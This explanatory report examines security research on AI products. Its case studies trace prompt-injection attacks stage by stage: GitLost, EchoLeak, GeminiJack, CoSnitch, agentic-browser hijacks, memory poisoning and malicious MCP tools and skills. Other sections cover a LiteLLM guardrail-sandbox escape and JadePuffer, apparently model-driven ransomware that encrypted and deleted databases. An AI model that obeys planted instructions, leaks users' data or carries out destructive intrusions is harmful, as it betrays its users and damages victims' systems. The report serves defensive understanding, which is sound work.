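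The timing also fits adoption as a cause. Trend Micro's count of AI flaws more than doubled in 2024, when companies were adopting the first wave of language-model tools after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Adoption also explains why Varonis moved on to the AI assistants added to products it already studied.

Nearly all the sources on AI adoption come from companies that sell something a worried customer might buy. HackerOne's *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* tells security chiefs that companies are racing to add AI and that each new model or connection may expose them. But the claim that adoption drew researchers to AI doesn't depend on HackerOne's judgment of the danger, because a lab has to study the products its customers use, even if most of them turn out to be reasonably safe.

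Investment probably affected the size of research teams more than their choice of subject. Zenity had already turned to AI when it raised its latest $125 million, so that money could enlarge the team but can't have caused its change of subject. Noma raised its money as an AI security company from the beginning, and that kind of funding adds new teams to the field without moving anyone away from ransomware or cloud research.

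Bounties matter more to freelancers. In the year to June 2025, HackerOne's programmes paid out 339% more for valid AI reports, while the number of those reports rose by 210%, so the average payment per AI report rose by about 40%. The average bounty across all kinds of flaw rose by only 4%, to $1,090. That difference could well draw people towards AI, since 75% of participants in a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), a rival platform, said hacking was becoming more about money than curiosity.

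The average could have risen without programmes raising their prices if researchers reported more serious AI flaws in the second year, since those would have earned more at the old rates. A salaried researcher at a company such as Varonis also has less reason to follow bounty prices than someone who lives on bounties. For a lab, the reward for a good finding is more often publicity or a better product than a bounty.

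### Has automation pushed researchers towards AI products?

Another explanation is that if AI tools can find common bugs cheaply, people who once earned a living from those bugs have to look elsewhere. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, stated a strong version of the premise about AI tools in a March 2026 post, which *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length.

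Ptacek argued that finding flaws suits AI agents unusually well. A model has absorbed vast amounts of source code and the published descriptions of every common type of bug. Much of the work is spotting a known type of bug in new code and working out whether an attacker can reach it. The agent can test its answer, because an exploit either works or fails, and it can keep trying for as long as its owner pays. Ptacek predicted that within months people would do much high-impact research, perhaps most of it, by giving an agent some source code and typing "find me zero days".

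This argument is about how people will find flaws, and most of its examples are conventional software such as Linux and Firefox. It would explain a move to AI products only if researchers found that the kinds of bugs they used to look for no longer paid, and then chose AI products over other work, such as finding harder bugs in the same software.

Ptacek put his forecast to experienced researchers and reported that none disagreed with its direction. One doubted how easy the transition would be, because modern software has several layers of defence that make a flaw hard to exploit even after an agent finds it. Another expected agents to produce variations on well-documented methods, but wondered whether they could recreate the many techniques that nobody has written down. If they can't, the best specialists in browsers or operating systems can keep working in their field for some time.

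Jericho accepted both doubts for the most difficult memory bugs, but thought they mattered less for ordinary attacks. Memory protections don't help a website that lets a stranger send commands to its database. He was also more sceptical about the tools. A couple of years earlier, he had asked ChatGPT to find a simple kind of web flaw in a code repository. Every result was false, and some of the files it named didn't exist. That test is too old to be strong evidence against the agents of 2026.

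Later evidence supports much of Ptacek's forecast. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025, AI agents had discovered, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. Only 268 CVEs from 2025 credit an AI system with the discovery, compared with 2,290 from January to October 2026. The 2026 figure was still under 3% of all CVEs from those months, but most entries don't name any tool, so the true share may be much higher.

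It is harder to show that routine bugs now pay less. Sprague told Zorz that they will become "harder to earn money from", because companies have less reason to pay for what an automated tool can find. Her company sells access to human researchers, so it benefits from the idea that people are moving to work machines can't do. HackerOne's earlier payments don't show a fall in price. HackerOne says automated testers are good at finding simple flaws such as cross-site scripting, which is common on the web and lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. In the year to June 2025, reports of cross-site scripting fell by 14% but total rewards for them fell by only 7%, so the average payment rose by about 8%. These payments predate the surge of 2026, and prices may have changed since.

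Researchers say AI has changed what they look for. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 active researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, though these need not be in AI products. When asked about their fastest-growing category, 72% named business logic flaws, which are mistakes in how a company's process works. Sprague's examples include abusing a refund procedure and bypassing an approval, both of which are possible in an online shop that uses no AI.

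Figures on researchers' use of AI tools have the same limitation. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty programme for flaws in the WordPress website software and its add-ons. Wordfence, which sells protection for WordPress sites, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share of reports with AI assistance rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by the spring. Researchers reported their own AI use, but Wordfence pays the same whether or not they used it, so they had little reason to lie. The researchers were all looking for flaws in WordPress software, so the increase doesn't show a move to AI targets.

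The Wordfence programme offers some evidence against the idea that automation drives people away. Its submissions rose by 453% from October 2025, to about five and a half times the earlier volume. If about a third of current reports involve no AI, that third is nearly twice the total October volume. Reports of WordPress flaws made without AI would then have grown too, either because more people were submitting them or because the same people were submitting more. Bugcrowd's survey found 82% of hackers using AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. The company says they automate the search for easy flaws to free time for harder ones, but it doesn't say that the harder ones are in AI products.

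Automation is also unlikely to have started the move, because much of the shift happened before AI tools could take over whole tasks. Zenity turned publicly to AI assistants in August 2024, Trend Micro's count more than doubled that year, and valid AI reports on HackerOne tripled in the year to June 2025. According to Lbath and colleagues, the first agents that could reliably find and confirm flaws in real software without help appeared in June 2025, or in August if only claims with checkable details count. People were already using AI as an assistant before then.

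Automation may since have added to the number of flaws found in AI products, and it can do so even when no experienced researcher has changed subject. Jericho pointed out that AI software has plenty of ordinary flaws, and he complained that unskilled hunters now go through it for easy finds, as they do with home routers. An agent that can search a database program for known types of bug can search a new AI tool in the same way.

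## What new kinds of flaw do AI assistants and agents have?

An AI agent that searches source code for known types of bug can miss some of the most serious flaws in AI products, because they aren't in the code. An assistant whose code works exactly as its programmers intended can still give a stranger someone else's files if the stranger puts the right words where the assistant will read them.

### How outside text steers an agent

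A model can't reliably separate its instructions from the other text it reads, so an outsider can steer it by putting instructions in an email or web page. These injected instructions can make a simple chatbot give a false or offensive answer, and they can also make an agent take actions using permissions the attacker doesn't have.

Levi, Noma's head of security research, told CTech that work on prompt injection often focuses on changing a model's output, while the harm from agents increasingly comes from changing the model's actions. An attacker can get a private document without stealing a password if he can influence something the owner's agent will read.

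An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can see private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of these can't leak private data to an outsider, though it might still do other damage, such as deleting files.

David C's preferred comparison, the confused deputy, covers much of this. The standard example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many people share. The compiler has permission to write to the computer's billing file because it records usage there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the bills.

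An attacker uses an agent in much the same way, but with more freedom. The compiler's user could choose only a file name, whereas someone who sends a malicious email can give an agent a new task in ordinary English. The compiler is also easier to fix, because its programmers can make it open each file with the permissions of the user who named it. Developers can do the same for an agent only if they know whose request it is carrying out. A model that processes an employee's question and a stranger's email together does not reliably track who asked for what.

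### GitLost, stage by stage

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. On a public repository, almost anyone can open an issue, a message that reports a bug or requests a change. In 2026 GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe in plain language how an AI agent should handle events such as a new issue. On 7 July, Noma announced GitLost, an attack on these workflows, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

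The attack begins with untrusted text. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned, and its agent then read the issue's title and body. The attacker didn't need access to the company's systems, a stolen password or coding skill. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the issue in Noma's demonstration looked like a request from a sales executive and included a question about a private repository among other items.

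The agent then has to treat that text as part of its job. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them. One reader quoted by InfoQ thought this made the request look like a continuation of the agent's current task. That is plausible, but Noma's test showed only that the change worked, not why.

The workflow gave the agent read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. When the agent requested a file from a private repository, GitHub allowed the request because the agent had permission to read the file. The attacker didn't have that permission, but the request didn't come from the attacker's account.

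In the last stage, the agent published the private repository's README file where the attacker could see it, using the comment-posting tool it needed to answer issues. A README usually introduces a project and is rarely a company's most sensitive file, but the agent also had access to the rest of the repository, so the same route could have exposed source code.

How much this matters to a company depends on how it has set up its workflows. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes GitLost to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. GitHub advises teams to give agents as few permissions as possible, and it runs agents' more privileged actions in separate jobs to limit the damage from an injection. That separation helps little when the workflow is meant to post public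 replies, but without access to private repositories, the agent could not have posted their contents.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing access keys between repositories. The Next Web reported that GitHub hadn't added the note and hadn't responded to The Register, a technology news site. Noma proposed a warning rather than a code change, which supports the view that the customer's configuration was a large part of the problem. Noma argues more broadly that a model's behaviour now enforces the boundaries that code used to enforce. This is only partly true of GitLost, because an ordinary permission setting decided which repositories the agent could read.

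The technique of using a public issue to get private data was also more than a year old. In May 2025 Willison described an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on agents connected to GitHub's official MCP server. A malicious issue in a public repository led the agent to reveal private information about the developer it was working for. Noma showed that the same attack could work on GitHub's own automated service, with no developer present to notice.

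Similar mistakes are fairly common in automated workflows on GitHub. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), by researchers at two universities and the AI security lab of the Chinese company 360, describes a tool that traces an outsider's text into an agent's prompt and then to whatever the agent can affect. The team ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, and it flagged 519 possible flaws. The researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows, and counted 343 as previously unknown.

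"Exploitable" here depends on the team's assumptions about the attacker, and some of these workflows may protect nothing valuable. The team also found a kind of attack that restricting the agent's tools wouldn't prevent. A later step in the workflow may act on the agent's answer, so an attacker can do harm just by influencing that answer.

### An email, a search and a click

Zenity's 2024 attack on Microsoft Copilot started with an email. An assistant that reads a mailbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, titled one post about this work "Copilot Vulnerable to RCE". RCE, or remote code execution, normally means running commands on someone else's machine, as DEVCORE did with Exchange. The term applies only loosely here, because the attacker's commands were sentences that Copilot carried out using the user's access.

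Zenity's talk "Living off Microsoft Copilot" takes its title from "living off the land", the hackers' practice of using tools the victim already has. Zenity's summary of the research covered both getting in and what an intruder can do afterwards. An assistant with access to a company's mail and files is also useful after the break-in, since an intruder who has taken over an employee's account can ask the assistant where the valuable documents are.

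EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, didn't require the victim to do anything in particular. To answer a question, Copilot searches the worker's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A malicious email could therefore end up in the same prompt as confidential material. Aim called this "LLM Scope Violation", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

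The attack took more work than GitLost. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, a single email had to get through several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and a filter that removed links. Aim reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" in its advisory, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

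Noma found GeminiJack in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says the flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of workplace assistants, and Vertex AI Search, a service for building AI search tools. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says an employee's routine search triggered the attack, which could have exposed emails, calendars and documents. Google has since fixed the flaw.

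Researchers call both attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a suspicious message, follow a link or approve anything, so training employees to spot phishing would not have helped. The victim may still have to use the assistant. In GeminiJack, he had to search for something.

CoSnitch does need the victim to click a link, and it begins with a fairly conventional web flaw. A link to Copilot can contain a prompt, which normally stays in the text box until the user presses Enter. Varonis found an undocumented setting that made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could then make Copilot search any accounts the victim had connected and send out the results using its ability to fetch web pages. In tests, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The task continued even if the victim closed the tab.

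Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no sign that attackers had used CoSnitch. The affected product was Copilot Personal, so a business was at risk mainly if its employees had connected work accounts to their personal assistant, although Varonis's write-up describes an attack that takes data "from enterprises".

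### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Some assistants keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. An attacker who gets an instruction into this memory doesn't have to inject it again. One CoSnitch attack hid instructions in a web page. When Copilot summarised the page, it could save the instructions to its memory while giving the user a normal-looking summary. In one example from Varonis, a planted note led Copilot to describe a known software flaw as harmless.

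Changing a password doesn't remove such a note, because the attacker never logged in. The user has to find it in Copilot's settings and delete it. If the harm comes long after the injection, it could also be difficult to investigate, since the victim may have forgotten the web page by then.

Attackers can reach an assistant's memory in several ways. According to CyberScoop, LayerX said it could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory by exploiting the victim's existing login. Notebookcheck reported that Zenity used a 16-year-old browser trick to add false entries to a browsing history, and that the browser's assistant later accepted those entries as facts about the user. Earlier browsers had no assistant that would read the history and act on it.

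Tool descriptions are another place where malicious instructions can persist. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a written description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. A dishonest server operator can put instructions to the model in that description, and the user may see only the tool's name. Checking the description once isn't enough, because a server can turn malicious after people have come to trust it. Zenity's *Black Hat USA* lists such "rug-pulled MCP servers" among the sources of malware for agents.

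Attackers have already done something similar with agents' add-on skills. Zenity (2026) described a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The attackers copied legitimate skills, let the copies build a clean record, and later added instructions to search developers' machines for passwords and keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings within hours of Zenity's report.

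Zenity says the affected family of skills had well over a million installations in total, but that figure doesn't show how many users received the malicious version or lost anything. Its counts of other bad skills differ, possibly because they cover different things. Zenity promised hundreds of malicious skills when it announced the talk, but its later summary mentioned "dozens of additional skills" with malicious or dangerous behaviour. Zenity also had a product to promote, since it launched a free service for testing skills at the same event.

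### Browsers that read one site and act on another

For about thirty years, web browsers have relied on the same-origin policy, a rule that prevents one website from reading another's content. It stops a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank balance in the next. The assistant in an agentic browser can read both tabs and act in either. If the malicious page can steer the assistant, it can use it to get information or take actions on the bank's site that the browser would otherwise block.

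Zenity demonstrated this at Black Hat in August 2026 against Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. It named the family of flaws PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to run harmful commands on their own computers. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that an email caused Claude to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts on other services, and that a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager through Comet.

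Atlas was the most hardened agentic browser Zenity Labs had tested, according to its *Grand Theft Atlas*. It couldn't open files on the computer, it blocked certain pages and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. Even so, a comment planted under a popular post on X led it to send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. A similar comment led it to prepare an Amazon order for the attacker, and according to CTech, another AI assistant completed the order. A confirmation step in one assistant is of limited use if that assistant can pass the job to another.

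Perplexity learned of the Comet flaws on 22 October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details 'PleaseFix' Flaws in Agentic Browsers*, and Zenity published them the following March. The Decoder reported that Perplexity and 1Password, the maker of the password manager, had released fixes, some of which users had to switch on. Zenity got round Perplexity's block on local files twice. Zenity also reported flaws in Claude and Atlas to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described those flaws as still unpatched in August.

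Some of the companies told Zenity that their browsers were behaving as intended. Zenity had received the same answer in 2025 when it reported AgentFlayer, its name for a set of attacks that hijacked several companies' workplace agents. Zenity said OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, while several other companies declined to change anything.

Academic researchers have found much the same weakness in agentic browsers. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. The designs varied widely, and four of the seven gave an attacker some way round the same-origin policy. The researchers carried out a complete attack on one of them. They concluded that in the least restrictive designs, the policy is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

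Roesner and Kohlbrenner's findings are better evidence of a general weakness than Zenity's list of dramatic takeovers, because they also show which browsers did well. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky, though it could also do the least. The University of Washington said that Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report and that Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. She said it was "still an open question" how to make these browsers safe.

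### How an agent hijack differs from older flaws

Researchers who moved to AI from SaaS or zero-day work brought expectations about what counts as a flaw and how developers fix one. The table compares typical cases from each kind of work.

| | SaaS permission flaw | Memory-corruption zero-day | Agent hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The service doesn't check whether this user may see this item | The program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data | The model follows an outsider's text while it has permissions the outsider lacks |
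| What the attacker needs | Often an ordinary account, sometimes only a web address | A way to deliver crafted data, and usually a lot of technical skill | A way to place text where the agent will read it |
| Repeatability | Works nearly every time | Depends on the software version and its memory defences | Varies with the wording, the model and chance |
| Traces left | Normal-looking requests in the provider's logs | Often crashes or unexpected programs running | The planted text, if it survives, and actions under the user's or agent's name |
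| Possible fix | Add the missing check | Correct the code and distribute a patch | Block the route, reduce permissions or require approval |

GitHub describes a typical SaaS permission flaw on its bug bounty site. Any member of an organisation could find out whether a repository existed, even without permission to view it, because the service checked only that the person belonged to the organisation. GitHub corrected the permission check, so people without permission could no longer find this out in this way. GitLost also exposed private repositories on GitHub, but the agent had permission to read them, so the cause was not a missing check.

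Memory corruption often occurs when a program opens a file whose contents don't match their stated size, and part of the file overwrites something else in memory. An attacker may be able to use this to run their own code. Modern systems make that difficult by shuffling the layout of memory, so a failed attempt can crash the program and alert someone. Once a researcher has a reliable exploit, though, the maker can run it before and after the patch to check whether the patch stops it.

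That kind of confirmation is harder with an agent. A model can produce different outputs from the same text, and its provider may update it between the report and the test. If an attack succeeds once in ten attempts, an engineer who tries it twice may think it doesn't work, but an attacker can send ten emails. A block on the researcher's exact wording may not stop a paraphrase.

The traces an attack leaves depend heavily on the product. GitLost leaves a public issue and a public reply. Varonis says CoSnitch produced nothing that customers' security tools would flag, because Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like an ordinary request for a web page to summarize. Microsoft may have had better records on its own servers. Varonis sells monitoring for AI assistants, so it benefits if customers believe their existing tools can't detect such attacks.

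### Are these really new classes of flaw?

Several labs have claimed to find the first flaw of its kind, but these claims don't hold up well. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability in June 2025. Zenity Labs had already published a post, listed among its 2024 posts, on how web browsing by AI agents "leads to 0click compromise". Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak may still deserve attention for the defences it defeated and the number of companies that use Copilot, but neither makes it a new class of flaw.

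The flaws' resemblance to older ones is another reason, besides the disputed dates, to doubt that they are new. SQL injection also let outsiders pass off commands as data, and security teams have warned about programs with too many permissions for decades. GitLost combines these two problems. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, similarly argues that developers added agents to browsers without the isolation that protects websites from one another. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agent.

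Zenity's Bargury (2026) partly agrees. In the summary of his talk *PleaseFix*, he says that cross-site scripting and other old browser attacks are "making a comeback". He calls the decisions that allowed them "design choices, not vulnerabilities", although the summary also presents PleaseFix as a new vulnerability class. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and "design choices" is more useful to developers because it identifies something they can change. For instance, Comet's designers chose to give its agent access to local files, and they could remove that access.

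Long-standing security practices would have stopped several of these attacks. Narrower permissions would have prevented GitLost. CoSnitch's one-click attack depended on Copilot running a prompt without confirmation, and web developers have long known not to let a link perform a sensitive action by itself. In both cases, a developer could have protected the data without making the model better at recognising malicious text.

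Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which lets a database safely accept text from anyone without losing any functionality. One Hacker News reader quoted by InfoQ argued that prompt injection is unavoidable because the user's input is meant to be an instruction. What the user types is meant to be an instruction, but an email that the assistant is summarising is not. GitHub issues fall in between, because a team wants its agent to respond to a stranger's request for help but not to a request for private files.

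Training can teach a model to make that distinction most of the time. Writing about Atlas in December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The company was relying on automated red teaming, further training and quick responses to new attacks. The admission is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading people that Atlas is safe, but it also lowers expectations of what the company must fix.

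Because the model has no reliable internal separation, the dependable protections are outside it, and many make the agent less useful. A workflow agent can often do its job without access to private repositories. An email assistant is harder to restrict because people want it to read their own files as well as strangers' messages. A browser agent that could never carry information between websites would be safer, but it couldn't compare prices in two shops or copy a flight time into a calendar. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results for Firefox are consistent with this trade-off.

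The confused deputy and excess privilege are therefore old problems, and most of the names labs have given to attacks on agents describe new places where these problems occur. The model itself has no close precedent. It has to read untrusted text to be useful, but it can't reliably detect when that text contains instructions meant to control it. Google and Microsoft fixed GeminiJack and CoSnitch by closing the routes those attacks used, but developers still have to expect researchers to find other routes into the same assistants.

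## Which familiar software flaws turn up in AI products, and who exploits them?

Much of the research on AI products finds old mistakes in AI infrastructure, the newer but conventional software around a model. Developers can patch most flaws in this software, though they can't fully remove prompt injection. Four common mistakes are servers that let anyone run code on them, model files that run code when opened, weak separation between customers on shared platforms, and services that don't properly check who a visitor is. Attackers already exploit the first of these.

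### Servers that run a stranger's code

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications from ready-made parts. Developers can add their own Python code, which Langflow checks through a web address. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, explains in *JADEPUFFER* that this address didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run Python on the server. Langflow's developers patched the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*.

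A workflow builder has to run its users' code, so the mistake was not checking who sent it. Noma's RufRoot flaw in the Ruflo connector also came from not requiring a login.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a company's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. An administrator can write a guardrail, a short Python function that inspects this traffic and blocks, for example, a prompt containing a password. The administrator can test the function in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to keep the code away from the rest of the server. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) reported a way out of the sandbox, a flaw later designated CVE-2026-40217.

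The sandbox relied on a list of forbidden words, such as "import". Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* shows how attackers get past it. They split a forbidden word into fragments and have Python join them after the check. They then use Python objects that still hold references to the program outside the sandbox, which lets them import anything. LiteLLM's standard installation package runs the gateway as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, so the escaped code also runs as root.

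X41 and LiteLLM differ on how much access an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. X41 scored it 8.7 out of 10 and rated the required privileges as low. At that point, X41 listed neither a fixed version nor a CVE identifier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), a database entry that links to LiteLLM's advisory, states that an attacker needs an administrator's credential in default configurations.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows why that requirement offered less protection than it seemed to. One flaw let an ordinary user create a key that opened administrator-only functions. Another let a user who had reached the right function change their own role to administrator. Combined with the sandbox escape, these flaws let a low-privilege user take control of the server.

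### Model files and shared platforms

A model file can contain code as well as the model's weights. Many older model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run instructions stored inside it. Python's documentation has long warned against opening untrusted pickle files. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

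PyTorch, widely used software for building and running models, has a loading option meant to load only weights and block anything that could run code. Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher, found that a malicious file could run code even with the option on. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed this in their advisory for CVE-2025-32434 and fixed it in version 2.6. The flaw affected people who had taken the recommended precaution, but only if they loaded such a file.

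A company that hosts models has to open strangers' files, so it needs to limit what a malicious file can reach. In April 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, tested Hugging Face's limits. Its researchers uploaded a pickle model containing a hidden command, and when they asked Hugging Face to run the model, the command ran on Hugging Face's servers. They then obtained the machine's cloud credentials and used them to gain wider access to the shared system, where they could potentially have reached other customers' models. Hugging Face confirmed the findings and said it had fixed the problems.

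This research is more than two years old and doesn't describe Hugging Face's current defences, but it still shows clearly how two familiar weaknesses combine. Wiz got in through a malicious model, and weak separation between customers would have let that one upload affect everyone else on the platform.

### Taking over a company's agents with an email address

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. In January 2026 AppOmni, a SaaS security company, published details of BodySnatcher, a flaw in how ServiceNow's assistant identified people who contacted it through outside chat services. Those services authenticated with a secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer. ServiceNow then matched the person to an employee's account using only an email address.

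An outsider who knew the shared secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator, without a password or a second login step. AppOmni used this flaw to make a ServiceNow AI agent create a new account with administrator rights.

ServiceNow confirmed in its advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The company said that on 30 October 2025 it had updated most of the systems it hosts, and that it knew of no attacks. AppOmni didn't have to trick the model with injected text, because ServiceNow had already identified the request as coming from an administrator. The agent made the identity flaw more useful to an attacker by providing a convenient way to carry out administrative tasks.

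### Why these flaws matter more beside a model

AI infrastructure often stores credentials for many other systems. According to Microsoft (2026), gateways and similar systems concentrate credentials, data access, model connections and the ability to run code in one place. An intruder who gets LiteLLM's master key can send requests through the gateway, but one who takes over the server can also read the keys issued by each model provider. The intruder can then use those keys from another computer, even after the company blocks access to the gateway. Attackers also steal access to models for their expensive computing power, a practice Sysdig named LLMjacking.

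Sysdig may have overstated what was on one Langflow server. Morin, a strategist at the company, told Muncaster for *AI Autopsy* (2026) that the server held keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database settings. Clark's technical report lists these as things the attacker searched for, so they may not all have been there. He does report that the attacker copied stored keys and credentials from Langflow's own database.

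### JadePuffer: from Langflow to a ransom note

JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator behind a ransomware attack in late June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The attack began on an internet-facing Langflow server that still lacked the patch for CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after its release. The attacker used the flaw to send the server a series of short Python programs, and Clark reconstructed the attack from them.

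The first programs identified the machine and searched it for passwords and keys. The attacker then copied Langflow's database and tried default passwords on other systems the server could reach. A file store still had its default username and password, and the attacker took a file of credentials from it. Another program made the Langflow server contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

The attacker's main target was a separate server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other software. The attacker logged in to MySQL with the database administrator's password, but Clark never saw it steal that password. It also attacked Nacos through a login bypass from 2021 and added its own administrator account.

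It then encrypted all 1,342 settings stored in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Finally, it deleted entire databases. The encryption program displayed the key once but didn't save or send it, so Clark concluded that paying couldn't have recovered the settings. According to a comment in the attacker's code, the deleted data had already been copied to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

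### Did a language model run the whole attack?

Sysdig says that a model ran the attack from entry to ransom note. Its best evidence is how the attacker handled errors. After the attacker created its Nacos account, the first login failed. Within 31 seconds, the attacker sent a 15-line program that deleted the account, changed the method for preparing the password and created the account again, and the next login worked. Later, when the attacker could not delete a database because other data depended on it, the attacker switched off the rule blocking the deletion and tried again.

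An ordinary attack script can repeat a failed step, but it is much less likely to contain the right correction for each of several unexpected errors. A person could also paste each error into a chatbot and run the reply, but that would be hard to keep up at this speed across more than 600 programs. The programs also contained comments explaining why the attacker had chosen particular databases. As with the attacks Morin described, the comments suggest that a model wrote the code. The quick corrections are better evidence that the model was also choosing the next step.

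Clark gives two further pieces of evidence. First, in sessions weeks apart, the attacker read ordinary text planted on the target and acted on its meaning. This would point strongly to a language model, but Clark doesn't give the text or describe the action, so outsiders can't assess this evidence. Second, the Bitcoin address appears as an example in many programming documents and could have come from a model's training data. But Clark also found that it belongs to a working wallet with 737 transactions, and he accepts that the operator may have supplied it deliberately.

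Clark told CyberScoop that a person still set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that the person also found the initial credentials. In his own report, Clark says only that the origin of the database password is unknown.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, another security company, thinks many reports overlooked the human operator. He told Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that the operator looked like an amateur because he hadn't made sure anyone kept the decryption key and hadn't given his own Bitcoin address. The lost key supports this view, but the address is weaker evidence because the wallet might be the operator's.

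Some details suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy set up to attract attackers, although Clark doesn't say so. Someone had planted text on it, and he writes that one stolen file ended up "inside the jail", a common term for a closed environment. The server was also still vulnerable when the attacker returned in July. A decoy would explain why Sysdig could record the attack so closely, and would mean that some of what the attacker found on the server was bait. Clark describes the database server as a real victim's production system, but neither the victim nor any other security company had confirmed the attack when The Decoder reported it.

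There is good evidence that a model chose and wrote most of the steps once the attack was under way, but the evidence doesn't show that a model decided by itself to attack this company.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the July attack, which used a more professional program called Encforge. Both attacks gave the same ransom contact, so they probably had the same operator. Encforge locks its encryption key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can unlock it, so an operator who holds the private key could decrypt files for a victim who paid. Encforge searches for about 180 file types, including common formats for model weights and training data, and it cannot send files out.

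Clark estimates that rebuilding one model a company had adapted for its own use would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The company would need to rebuild it only if it had no usable backup. A company running an unmodified public model can download it again.

### What Zenity's decoys recorded

Zenity runs a network of honeypots, which are decoy systems with no real data. Almost anyone who contacts one is therefore scanning the internet, testing or attacking. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys that imitate model servers, gateways, agents and MCP servers across several cloud providers and regions. Zenity doesn't say how many it has. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts in total.

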